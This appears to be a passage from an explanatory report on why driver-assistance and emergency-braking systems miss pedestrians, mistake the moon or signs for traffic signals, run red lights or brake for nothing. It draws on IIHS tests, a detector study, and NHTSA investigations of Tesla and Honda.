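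IIHS now puts more weight on performance in the dark. According to IIHS's *Front crash prevention*, two trials use adult mannequins at night. In one, the mannequin crosses the road in front of cars travelling at 12 and 25 mph. In the other, it stands near the edge of the lane, facing away from traffic, as cars approach at 25 and 37 mph. Testers run both trials with low and high beams. The only daylight trial uses a child mannequin that runs out from behind parked vehicles. Cars earn points for their average speed reduction over three runs at each speed. IIHS says carmakers are already responding by working on night-time performance.

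### Hidden legs and unfavourable poses

Even in good light, detectors find some pedestrians more easily than others. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight research detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. Each pedestrian was more than 60 pixels tall and had labels for 17 points on the body, such as the ankles, elbows and eyes, and for whether each point was hidden. At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22% of the pedestrians on average. The table shows how much the miss rate rose under different conditions at that threshold.

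| Condition | Compared with | Rise in miss rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden ankle, knee or hip | Same joint visible | 21.1 |
| Hidden wrist, elbow or shoulder | Same joint visible | 12.2 |
| Hidden eye, ear or nose | Same feature visible | 4.7 |
| Legs straight and close together | Legs apart or a knee bent | 6.8 |
| Both arms fairly straight | An elbow bent by 90 degrees or more | 4.9 |
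| Side view | Back view | 6.3 |
| Side view | Front view | 3.0 |

Hidden legs had by far the largest effect on whether the systems missed a pedestrian. A typical case is a person standing behind a parked car with only the head and upper body in view. Joints on the same body are usually hidden together, so the figure for a hidden knee partly reflects a hidden ankle and hip, and the increases for each joint cannot be added together.

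Software that detects a person whose legs are hidden can still misjudge the distance if it relies on where the feet meet the road. In the earlier example of a camera 1.4 metres above the road, the feet of a woman 20 metres away appeared 140 pixels below the horizon. If a low wall hides the bottom 60 centimetres of her body, the lowest visible part of her is 80 pixels below the horizon. Software that mistakes this point for her feet calculates that she is 35 metres away, so it may brake too late.

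The effects of pose are smaller, but they involve people a car particularly needs to detect. Someone crossing the road is side-on to the car, and so looks narrower than from the front or back. Someone whose legs are straight and close together is usually standing still, perhaps waiting to cross. A standing person's outline is more like a post than a walking person's is, though the study did not test whether detectors confuse standing people with posts.

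The result for arms is hard to explain by a shortage of training examples, although detectors do tend to do worse on what they have rarely encountered in training. People with straight arms were about three times as common in the test images as people with a bent elbow, yet the detectors missed them more often. The detectors were trained on different images, but there is little reason to think that straight arms are rare in other street scenes.

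Distance does not explain the differences either. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, the effects were in the same direction and about as large. Crowding may still explain part of the result, since people waiting at a kerb often stand in groups and partly hide one another. The researchers could not rule this out because they compared different people in different poses.

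The choice of detector affected the miss rate more than any pose did. At a threshold of 0.25, Cascade R-CNN missed 5.6% of the pedestrians, while MGAN missed 41.9%. Cascade R-CNN also had the smallest gaps between poses. Extra training on pedestrians narrowed most of the gaps for a general-purpose detector. None of these detectors came from a production car, and a car that tracks people over many images could detect some of the pedestrians missed in a single image.

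Khoshkdahan and colleagues summarise earlier studies of how detection varies with a pedestrian's age, skin tone and gender. One found that detectors missed children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. Another found that precision in low light was 2.8% lower for people with darker skin, and a third found that the miss rate was 1.19% higher for women than for men.

### Children running into the road

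A child who runs out from behind a vehicle is small, shows the car a side view and is partly hidden at first. In July 2025, the Chinese car-media platform Dongchedi published videos of a test that included this situation. For the test, Dongchedi closed public roads to traffic and ran cars with Level 2 driver assistance through staged accident scenarios, with mannequins in place of people. All the city scenarios took place in daylight and good weather, according to Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*.

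In one scenario, two scooters stopped in their own lane to let four children pass, and the children then ran out in front of the test car. Of the 26 cars, 11 hit the child mannequins. The other 15 make up 58% of the cars, which matches the share that *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) reports as stopping safely. Some cars slowed before the children had left the kerb. Electrek does not mention a marked crossing in this scenario. In another scenario, with a pedestrian in a crosswalk, a Denza Z9 turned sharply left, ran over a child mannequin and kept driving.

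The cars in Dongchedi's driver-assistance test passed 103 of 233 city trials, or 44%, according to ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate*. The pass rate is a poor measure of how well they detect pedestrians, because only two of the nine city scenarios included any. The others included a U-turn, a reversing car and a broken-down car on a roundabout.

Critics objected that Dongchedi gave each car only one attempt at each scenario. A car that would stop for the children eight times out of ten would still have a one in five chance of failing. Electrek described a second try for a Tesla Model 3 and repeated attempts by a Zeekr to reach the children's scenario, which suggests that the rule had exceptions. Bloggers complained that Dongchedi had changed speeds and following distances between models, and some suspected human interference or blocked sensors. Others considered the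 scenarios too extreme to represent ordinary driving.

Dongchedi replied that it had tested all the cars under standardised conditions, that the results describe performance only in these scenarios, and that it had not meant to rank brands. If the speeds did vary, a comparison between two particular cars means little, because a faster car needs more room to stop. The objections matter less for the broader finding that many of these systems can fail to stop for a child in daylight. But a pass-or-fail result does not show whether a car missed the children, detected them late, or detected them and braked too gently.

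### Glare, fog and cameras that stop working properly

Bright sun can push part of an image to its maximum brightness, so that a person and the road behind them turn the same white. Light that scatters inside the lens or on a dirty windscreen also reduces contrast in the rest of the image. Fog and dust scatter light between the person and the camera, and the loss of contrast grows quickly with distance. A standard approximation is

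contrast at the camera = contrast close up × e^(−3d/V)

where d is the distance to the person and V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which about 5% of the contrast remains. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a person 22 metres away keeps about half of their contrast. At 61 metres, which is roughly the braking distance from 70 mph, they keep only 16%.

A detector that finds nobody in such an image produces an empty list, as it would on an empty road. Confidence scores do not help, because the detector gives them only to the objects it proposes. The car therefore needs separate software to check whether its cameras are working well enough. Tesla developed such a degradation detection system in mid-2021, when it began removing radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone.

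A fatal crash in Arizona led NHTSA to examine how well Tesla's Full Self-Driving works. On 28 November 2023, drivers had crashed in blinding sun glare on a highway between Flagstaff and Phoenix. Johna Story, 71, had got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic around the crashed cars, according to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, and was not at a crossing. A Tesla Model Y with Full Self-Driving engaged, a camera-only Level 2 system, hit her at high speed and killed her.

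Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal 'Full Self-Driving' pedestrian crash* describes Story's death as the first known pedestrian death tied to Full Self-Driving. A Tesla on Autopilot had already killed a woman in Key Largo in 2019, so TTNews is wrong to call Story's death the first linked to any Tesla automation. Story's daughter sued Tesla, which settled on undisclosed terms, according to *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* (Chen, June 2026). Human drivers had already crashed in the same glare, so the conditions were hard for anyone, though a dazzled driver knows they can't see well and can slow down.

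NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including the one that killed Story. By 18 March 2026 the agency had identified nine incidents, and it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 Teslas.

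NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that closed the preliminary evaluation, reports that the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. A warning that late is almost useless, because at 70 mph a driver who takes one second to react needs it about three seconds before the car would reach the obstacle.

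Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, Full Self-Driving "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". This is stronger evidence of outright misses than any of the Californian pedestrian cases, although it concerns vehicles. A pedestrian is smaller than a car and has no tail lights, so conditions that hide a car from the software would probably hide a person too. NHTSA has not said publicly whether the software detected Story.

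Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, seven months after Story's death and one day after submitting a report on the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented those three crashes, and it probably would not have changed the other six incidents.

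In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also believed that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting of similar crashes, so the count of nine may be too low. NHTSA extended its concern to the updated system in its opening document for the engineering analysis and added six recent incidents for study.

The software that checks the cameras can miss fog or glare, leaving the car to drive on with impaired cameras, or raise false alarms on clear days, which drivers may learn to ignore. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks for the number of correct detections, misses and false alarms for two versions of this software, and for the thresholds they use. It also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to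 more misses.

NHTSA also asks in the letter why, in 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. It quotes a post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether this is accurate. A driver who believes Musk's claim has less reason to take over when fog appears. According to NHTSA, the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

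The letter limits "reduced visibility" to conditions that the car cannot clear by itself. It lists general rain and darkness as examples that wipers and headlights may clear, so an ordinary dark road does not appear to count. But headlights are not always enough for AEB to work in the dark. In the IIHS tests, the Honda did not slow for any of the four outfits on an unlit track with its low beams on.

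NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to answer. In an article about a crash on 13 October, Digital Trends still described the engineering analysis as under way.

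## Why did a Tesla take the moon for an amber traffic light?

In July 2021, on a highway in North Carolina, a Tesla's software reported the moon as an amber traffic light. Unlike a pedestrian hidden by fog or glare, the bright, round, yellow moon was clearly visible to the camera. No technical explanation from Tesla is publicly known. Geometry shows that a low moon and an amber light can look almost identical in a single image, but the car should be able to tell them apart after half a second of driving.

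### Jordan Nelson's video

Jordan Nelson had just subscribed to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance, and was trying it on a local four-lane highway. He recalls in NDTV's *Tesla Autopilot Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* (2021) that the car was "hesitating a little bit" where it would normally have held its speed. He looked up and saw a nearly full moon directly ahead, yellower than usual because of smoke from wildfires on the west coast.

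On 22 or 23 July (the AI Incident Database's *Incident 145* gives both dates), Nelson posted a clip on Twitter showing the car's screen and the view through the windscreen. On the screen, an amber light appears, comes closer and passes the car, and then another appears. There are 13, according to Udayavani's *Tesla's Autopilot feature mistakes moon for yellow traffic light* (2021). In the post, reproduced in Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light*, Nelson told Elon Musk that the car "wanted to keep slowing down".

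It is less clear how much the car slowed, because the speed on its display doesn't visibly change. When another Twitter user asked about this, Nelson replied that the car hesitated slightly when a light appeared, rather than slowing firmly, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light*. The car could have done this without changing the display. If it slowed at 1 metre per second squared for three tenths of a second, it would lose about 0.7 mph, which the driver might feel but a display in whole miles per hour might not show. So although the clip is good evidence of a false detection, it is weak evidence that the car braked dangerously.

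The car may have had forward radar as well as cameras, because nobody has identified its model and Tesla had only begun to remove radar that year. Radar cannot sense colour, so it would not have helped to read the light.

Another owner replied with a video of the same fault as in Nelson's car, according to Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021). Tesla had released the function involved, Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, in early 2020. It was still in beta, and owners had to switch it on. Jalopnik expected Tesla to fix the problem soon, but there is no public record of whether or how it did.

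### Why the moon fits

The moon is about 3,474 kilometres wide and 384,000 kilometres away, so it spans an angle of about 0.52 degrees. A traffic light lens 30 centimetres wide spans the same angle from about 33 metres away. In the earlier example camera, with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, both are about 18 pixels wide. If software classified the moon as a standard traffic light lens and estimated the distance from its apparent size, it would place the moon about 33 metres down the road.

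The moon can also appear at the same height as a traffic light. A signal 4 metres above the camera stands about 7 degrees above the horizon at that distance, and the moon passes through that height within an hour or so of rising. A nearly full moon rises around sunset, so a driver heading towards it at dusk sees it just above the road, where a signal would hang.

Colour and darkness also make the moon look like a traffic light. Air and smoke scatter blue light more than red, which turns a low moon yellow. As the sky darkens, the black housing of a real signal becomes hard to distinguish, and the lit lens may be the only part that stands out. A single amber disc can also be a real signal, because some American roads have a lone flashing amber light as a warning. Nelson described what the software reported as a "yellow flashing traffic signal".

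A higher threshold might not have prevented the error. If the moon scored as high as real signals do, any threshold that rejected it would also have rejected many of them.

### What should have told them apart

A moving car gets much closer to a traffic light in a second, but not measurably closer to the moon. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), it reaches a light 33 metres away in about 1.3 seconds. The table shows how the light and the moon should look to the example camera on a straight, level road if both start at the same height in the image.

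| Time | Distance to signal | Signal's width | Signal's height above the horizon | Moon's width | Moon's height above the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 33 m | 18 pixels | 242 pixels | 18 pixels | 242 pixels |
| 0.1 s | 30.5 m | 20 pixels | 262 pixels | 18 pixels | 242 pixels |
| 0.5 s | 20.5 m | 29 pixels | 390 pixels | 18 pixels | 242 pixels |

In the first tenth of a second, the signal's width grows by less than two pixels, which is easy to confuse with the normal jitter of a detection box. Position is a much better cue, because the signal moves up the image by 20 pixels in the same time. After half a second, the signal and the moon look nothing alike.

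Software can use this to estimate how far away the bright disc is. If the disc moves less than one pixel in the image while the car drives 12.5 metres, it must be at least 3 kilometres away. At that distance, its angle above the horizon would put it about 370 metres up, far higher than any traffic light. This assumes that the software corrects almost perfectly for the camera's tilt. But even with an error of one degree, or about 35 pixels, the disc must be at least about 100 metres away and 12 metres above the camera, which is still too far and too high for the signal it resembles.

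The lights on Nelson's screen are a clue to why this didn't happen, though any explanation is a reconstruction, not an account of Tesla's method. The software may have estimated the light's distance once, from the disc's size, and then moved the light towards the car at the car's own speed without checking it against later images. When that light had passed, the moon was still in view, so the software placed a new light ahead.

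The lights appear at a rate that roughly fits this idea. NDTV's *Tesla Autopilot Features Mistakes Moon For Traffic Light* (2021) gives the clip's length as 23 seconds, so the 13 lights appear about 1.8 seconds apart. In that time, the car would cover 44 metres at 25 metres per second, or 35 metres at 20 metres per second. Both distances are close to the 33 metres at which a standard lens would look as large as the moon. The match is loose because we don't know the car's speed and the clip may have been cut.

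The tracking may also have failed. Software that had placed a signal 33 metres ahead would predict that its image would soon move upwards. When the disc did not move, the tracker may have treated it as a second object instead of correcting the position of the first. Each supposed light would then have been tracked too briefly to reveal the error. Only the display may have worked this way, while the software that controlled the car's speed used different information.

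The distance might also explain why the car only hesitated. At 25 metres per second, hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 39 metres, so the car could not have stopped for a signal 33 metres away. A driver who sees a light turn amber that close drives on. If Tesla's software followed a similar rule, it might have slowed slightly when each light appeared and then kept going.

Business Insider objects that the moon is a constant and not an extreme case, so any self-driving system should recognise it. This is a fair criticism, because a car with a clock, satellite positioning and a known heading could calculate where the moon is. But software that ignored any light in that part of the image could miss a real signal in front of the moon. Checking how the light moves avoids this problem.

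### The sun, two signs and a lorry

Business Insider collected four other confusions Tesla owners had reported. They involve the same kind of driver assistance, but the article does not list each car's sensors. The cases come from clips and complaints that owners chose to share, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

The most similar case involves the sun, which owners said their cars had mistaken for a red light. The sun looks almost the same size as the moon and reddens near the horizon. It is far brighter than any signal, but a camera cannot measure how much brighter once its pixels reach their maximum value. The movement test works just as well here, as long as glare does not hide the rest of the scene. A false red light could be more serious than a false amber one because a red light requires a full stop.

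In April 2020, soon after Tesla released the function, an owner filmed his car mistaking a roadside Burger King sign for a stop sign. The car began to slow on a 40 mph (64 km/h) road, then carried on. Knowing the sign's distance could correct this mistake by revealing its true size. A restaurant sign 3 metres wide and 120 metres away, for example, looks as wide as a 75-centimetre stop sign at 30 metres. After one second at 40 mph, the stop sign would look two and a half times as wide, but the restaurant sign would look only 18% wider. This kind of correction would explain why the car stopped slowing, but the video does not show the cause. Tesla fixed the error in a later update, and Burger King offered a free Whopper to owners whose cars had stopped at its signs by mistake.

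A stop sign pictured on a billboard caused a more serious error. In April 2021, an owner found that his car always came to a full stop at the same place in the middle of a road, and traced this to the billboard. Distance is less useful here because the billboard stands beside the road, so the picture grows and shifts much as a real stop sign would. An accurate distance will reveal a picture that is larger or smaller than a real sign, but not a life-size one. The software also needs context: the sign is part of a larger image, and there is no junction. Even these clues have exceptions, because road workers hold up stop signs and school buses carry them on folding arms, often far from any junction.

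One clip shows a Tesla behind a lorry carrying traffic lights. The detector identified the lights correctly, but they were not controlling any traffic. If the car follows the lorry at the same speed, the lights stay the same size and in the same place in the image, as the moon does. Even a correct distance estimate would not resolve the confusion unless the software also worked out that the lights were moving along the road. Their position on the back of a lorry should be enough to show that they are cargo.

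| Reported as | What was there | Kind of confusion | Cue that should resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amber light | The moon | Lookalike | Distance, from the lack of growth and movement |
| Red light | The sun | Lookalike | Distance, from the lack of growth and movement |
| Stop sign | Burger King sign | Lookalike | Distance, which gives the true size |
| Stop sign | Picture on a billboard | Picture of the real thing | Context: a larger image around it and no junction |
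| Traffic lights | Lights on a lorry | Real thing out of use | Context: the lights travel with the lorry |

An accurate map of signals and stop signs would contradict all five reports, but a car that relied only on the map would miss temporary signals. Each of these errors has an identifiable cause, unlike much phantom braking.

Security researchers have caused similar errors on purpose by projecting images of people and road signs, which some driver-assistance systems treated as real. A projection, like the billboard, is a picture of the real thing, so a system that relies only on appearance has no basis for rejecting it.

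### Teslas that ran red lights

Traffic-light recognition can also fail by missing a real light. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 into Teslas that broke traffic laws with Full Self-Driving engaged. It covers all Teslas equipped with the system, including older cars built with radar. The agency started with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Some reports concern cars that entered opposing lanes or went straight on from a turning lane, so the totals include more than red-light violations.

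NHTSA listed 18 complaints, one media report and six crashes involving red lights. In each crash, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of the crashes caused injuries. These reports can't be used to calculate a rate, because owners choose whether to complain and the agency did not yet have figures for how far the cars had driven with the system on.

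The evidence is mixed on whether the software failed to detect the red lights or detected them and drove on. Some drivers alleged that the car did not detect the signal's state correctly or show it on the display, which would be a miss, or a misclassification with the same effect. But in at least some of the crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely before it entered the junction. It had probably detected the red light, although it might have stopped for another vehicle or because of the junction's layout.

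One complaint on NHTSA's list describes such a case in Florida. According to vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11664345*, which copies the complaint, the car waited first in line at a red light for about 45 seconds, then suddenly accelerated through it. There was no cross traffic and nobody was hurt. If the account is accurate, the software had plenty of time to detect the light, so poor visibility or late detection is an unlikely cause.

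The software may have detected a green light for another lane and applied it to its own, or briefly read the red light as green. It may also have read the red light correctly and planned to go anyway, perhaps in response to traffic moving nearby. All three can look the same from the driver's seat, but the car acts on wrong information about the signal only in the first two.

Several of the incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the state's transport authority and police, NHTSA concluded that the problem might be repeatable. This suggests that something about the place contributed, such as the arrangement of the signals or an error in the map, since random detection errors would be spread more widely. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to address the problem there, but that might not prevent the same error at other junctions with a similar layout.

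A driver has little time to correct a car that starts moving against a red light. If the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it travels 4 metres in the first two seconds, which can be enough to carry it over the line and into the junction. The driver also has less reason to expect trouble from a car that has already stopped correctly. NHTSA is therefore also examining what warning drivers received.

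By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asked for a timeline of each crash starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline had to include how the system classified the signal, whether that classification was accurate, whether it conflicted with map data, what the display showed and what the car planned to do. For many of the crashes, these entries could show where the fault lay. It lay in the planning if the system classified the signal as red when the car set off, and in perception or the map if the system classified it as green or detected no signal.

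Tesla's switch to an end-to-end network may make the answer less clear, because the driving plan need not depend on the light on the display. The switch also makes it hard to connect these cases to the moon error. Tesla may have made its software less sensitive to false lights after 2021 and so caused it to miss real ones, but there is no public evidence of this, and the software had changed too much in four years for anyone to infer it from the two errors.

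NHTSA also included railway crossings in its definition of the alleged defect. Digital Trends describes one case in which a driver said that Full Self-Driving failed to slow for a crossing in fog while a train was passing, and that he swerved at the last moment. This is the driver's own account, and the fog could have hidden the train and the signals from the cameras.

Tesla's answers were originally due on 19 January 2026. After a first five-week extension, NHTSA gave the company until 9 March to deliver crash data and video, according to Electrek (2026). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) then set a further schedule for the crash timelines, ending on 17 April. For incidents without the agreed data, Tesla was to write a detailed narrative instead, so some crashes may never have a complete electronic record.

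Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reports that in early September 2026 the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of NHTSA's process, and had not led to a recall. A timeline that Digital Trends published in October lists no move to a later stage either. Sina also claims that investigators suspect the system's decisions more than its detection, because some cars had stopped first. That is a reasonable inference, but NHTSA did not draw it in its opening document, and two months later the agency was still asking Tesla whether the system had perceived the signals accurately.

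The public crash data cannot settle the question. Electrek found that Tesla had withheld the crash description as confidential business information in all but two of its 3,953 reports in the federal data. One of those two had no description, and in the other Tesla wrote that it had filed the report by mistake.

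## How often do cars brake for nothing, and what harm has followed?

Public records are mostly drivers' complaints, so they can't be used to work out how often cars brake for nothing. They are more informative about the harm. NHTSA closed its investigation of phantom braking in Teslas in June 2026 without identifying any crashes, but it has counted dozens of alleged crashes in Hondas whose drivers said the emergency brakes came on with nothing in the way.

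### The Tesla investigation

NHTSA opened investigation PE22002 on 16 February 2022, after owners of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars complained of sudden slowing on fast roads. The investigation covered adaptive cruise control, which controls only the car's speed, and the Level 2 systems Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, but not AEB. According to the opening document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), drivers reported that the braking was random and often happened several times in one drive.

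By the time it closed the case on 29 June 2026, NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints and Tesla had 25,731 reports. After removing duplicates, the agency counted 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the closing document. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) in one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Those figures cover a wide range of decelerations:

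| Speed lost | Over 1 second | Over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 4.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| 20 mph | 8.9 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |

The lowest figure corresponds to gentle braking and the highest to an emergency stop. NHTSA does not report which combinations of speed loss and braking time were common, and both come from complaints by drivers who had just been frightened. A car that loses 15 mph in two seconds, the middle of both ranges, decelerates at 3.4 m/s², which is firm enough to alarm passengers.

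Many of the drivers described sunny weather with shadows on the road. A shadow is flat, but in a single image it can look like a low obstacle. For the earlier example camera, mounted 1.4 metres above the road, a shadow that starts 40 metres ahead and runs 15 metres along the road appears 19 pixels high, the same as an upright object 38 centimetres tall at 40 metres. After the car drives another 20 metres, the shadow is 60 pixels high and the object only 38, so software that compares images can tell them apart. Driving those 20 metres at 70 mph takes about two thirds of a second, and a system that reacts sooner may already have begun to brake. NHTSA has not explained how shadows could trigger the braking, so this is only one possible mechanism.

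Radar might have helped, because a shadow returns no echo. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with the transition" to cameras alone in mid-2021. The timing doesn't prove that the loss of radar caused the braking, because Tesla was also changing its camera software, and a new version might have reacted to shadows even in a car with radar.

NHTSA closed the case because it saw a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". The cars stayed in their lanes and didn't stop completely, and drivers typically ended the slowdown by pressing the accelerator. The cars behind did not get close enough to hit them. Reports had also become rare, with 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 before the closure. Tesla had released two software updates aimed at unexpected slowing in February and March 2022. NHTSA required nothing further of Tesla, but said that closing the case did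 not rule out a safety defect and that it could act again.

### Why complaints are a poor measure of frequency

If each of the 695,000 Teslas was driven 10,000 miles a year for four years, they covered about 28 billion miles in total, and the 25,900 incidents would amount to about one per million miles. Drivers who reported several incidents in a single drive had a much higher rate. Either a few cars braked often or most drivers never reported what happened, and it is impossible to tell which from the total. NHTSA also lists 3,547 unique vehicle numbers but doesn't explain which reports they cover. If they cover all 25,900 incidents, about one car in 200 was involved, with an average of seven incidents each.

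Publicity increases the number of complaints. NHTSA had 99 complaints about Teslas at the end of 2021 and 314 when it opened the case less than seven weeks later. The opening document lists 354 for the same date, and NHTSA has not explained the difference. NHTSA noticed that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage, though a software change could also cause such a jump.

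The Honda complaints show a similar effect. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024), a letter to Honda, lists the reference numbers of 1,397 complaints. NHTSA appears to assign these numbers in order of arrival. They span a range of more than 600,000, yet 200 of them fall within a run of about 2,200. Judging by the numbers in other NHTSA documents, that run began shortly after the agency opened its Honda investigation in February 2022 and lasted about two weeks. A smaller cluster seems to date from April 2024, when NHTSA escalated the case. Owners probably learned from the news that they could report something that had already happened, since the cars are unlikely to have braked more often in just those weeks.

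Complaints can also fall while the braking continues, because drivers get used to it, stop using cruise control or sell the car. Many Honda owners told NHTSA that dealers could not reproduce the problem or had called it normal operation, which gives an owner little reason to report it again. The fall in Tesla incidents may therefore mean the updates worked, owners stopped reporting, or both.

The number of complaints also depends on how easily owners can report a problem. Tesla had about 22 reports for every complaint that NHTSA received. In a later investigation of two other Honda models, the ratio was about four to one. Ranking carmakers by either count would partly measure how they collect complaints.

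Even an accurate count of complaints would not measure false detections, because a driver who sees an empty lane cannot rule out that the car reacted to a vehicle in the next lane or slowed for a wrong speed limit. To calculate a rate, researchers would need a log of every braking event, the distance driven with the system on, and a judgement on whether each event was necessary. In its letter to Honda, NHTSA asked for the braking logs linked to complaints and for any limit that Honda had set on the system's rate of false positives.

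### Crashes and injuries in Hondas

Five days after the Tesla case, NHTSA opened an investigation of Honda's Collision Mitigation Braking System, a form of AEB. *Honda Preliminary Evaluation PE22003* lists a camera and radar among the system's components. The case initially covered about 1.7 million CR-Vs and Accords. Six of the 278 complaints at that point described a collision with minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022).

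In April 2024, NHTSA added newer cars to the case and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can demand a recall. By then it had 1,294 complaints, including 31 of alleged crashes and 50 of alleged injuries. After adding Honda's records and counting each car once, NHTSA found 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries that might be related. Since there were more injury incidents than crashes, the braking itself probably hurt some people.

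| | Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | Honda CR-V and Accord | Honda Insight and Passport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model years | 2021–2022 | 2017–2022 (Accord from 2018) | 2019–2022 (Passport to 2023) |
| Function | Cruise control and Level 2 systems | AEB | AEB |
| Sensors | Cameras and radar, then cameras alone | Camera and radar | Not stated by NHTSA |
| Cars covered | 695,000 | About 3 million | 295,125 |
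| Reports | 25,900 | 2,876 | 475 |
| Alleged crashes | 0 | 47 | 3 |

The total of 2,876 reports for the CR-V and Accord comes from Carrier Management (2024), and the Insight and Passport figures from NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025). NHTSA also reviewed 264 similar reports about the Volkswagen Atlas, including two of crashes and eight of injuries, and upgraded its investigation in December 2024, according to *Volkswagen Preliminary Evaluation PE23017*.

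Fleet size does not explain why the Tesla investigation found no crashes. At the rate alleged for the CR-V and Accord, 695,000 Teslas would have had about 11 crashes. The comparison is rough because many of the Hondas had been on the road for longer. The Honda crashes are also only alleged, and drivers who have crashed have a reason to blame the brakes.

Honda told NHTSA that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits. In a class action over the CR-V and Accord, it similarly argued that the system was imperfect but not defective, and that the owner's manuals explained its limitations. Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026) reports that the federal jury rejected the contract claims in March 2026 but deadlocked on a claim under California consumer law. Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking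 Case Against Honda* nevertheless presents the outcome as a complete win for the company.

On 24 July 2026, Honda announced a software update for 2018–2020 Accords and 2017–2019 CR-Vs. The first version of its *Product Update* (2026) told dealers that "unexpected vehicle deceleration may occur" because of "software programming issues". A week later, Honda removed that explanation. The second version says the update will "enhance driver experience" by changing when and how strongly the car slows. Both versions list the same software identification numbers, so Honda appears to have changed only the description.

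Honda planned to start notifying owners in late August, according to *Product Update* (Blank, 2026), a notice to dealers. The update is not a recall, and NHTSA has not publicly announced a recall or the end of its CR-V and Accord investigation. The Insight and Passport case was still pending in December 2025, according to *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*.

The second version also mentions adaptive cruise control, which may have caused some of the braking that owners blamed on AEB. NHTSA had allowed for this in its 2024 letter by asking Honda to identify which system triggered the braking in each incident.

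### Why unneeded emergency braking is worse

Cruise control slows a car to keep a speed or a gap, whereas AEB may use the full force of the brakes. The difference matters most to the driver behind. If that driver brakes in the same way as the car in front, but later, the gap shrinks by

distance lost = speed lost by the front car × delay

Suppose two cars are travelling at 70 mph, one second (31 metres) apart. If cruise control slows the front car by 15 mph, the second driver can wait 4.7 seconds before slowing by the same amount. If it slows the car by 20 mph, the second driver has 3.5 seconds. If AEB brings the front car to a standstill, the second driver has one second, and many drivers need longer than that to react to something unexpected. Some of the Honda complaints involved large changes of speed, though not every false activation of AEB lasts until the car stops.

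This arithmetic fits NHTSA's view that the Teslas didn't lose enough distance to cause a collision. But a driver following half a second behind has half as long to react in each case, and a lorry may not be able to brake as hard as the car in front.

Emergency braking can also be harder for the driver to cancel than braking under cruise control. With cruise control on, the driver's foot is usually off the accelerator, so pressing the pedal clearly means the driver wants to keep going. AEB can activate while the driver is already pressing the pedal, and the software then has to distinguish a driver who wants to override the brakes from one who hasn't reacted yet. NHTSA asked Honda whether drivers must release the accelerator completely before they can override the system. If so, a startled driver has to lift their foot and press again while the car is braking hard.

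### Drivers who switch the system off or override it

A driver who no longer trusts a system to brake correctly may switch it off. A Tesla driver who stops using cruise control loses some convenience but still has AEB, which monitors the road separately. A Honda driver who turns off the Collision Mitigation Braking System loses its protection in a real emergency, including the reduction in pedestrian crashes that IIHS found for AEB.

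Other drivers may leave the system on and learn to press the accelerator whenever the car slows for no obvious reason. The Tesla drivers who complained typically did this, and it is the right response on an empty road. But if 19 out of 20 sudden slowdowns have no cause, a driver who overrides all of them will also override the one that has a real cause. At 70 mph, the car gets up to 31 metres closer to whatever it detected for each second that the driver cancels the braking.

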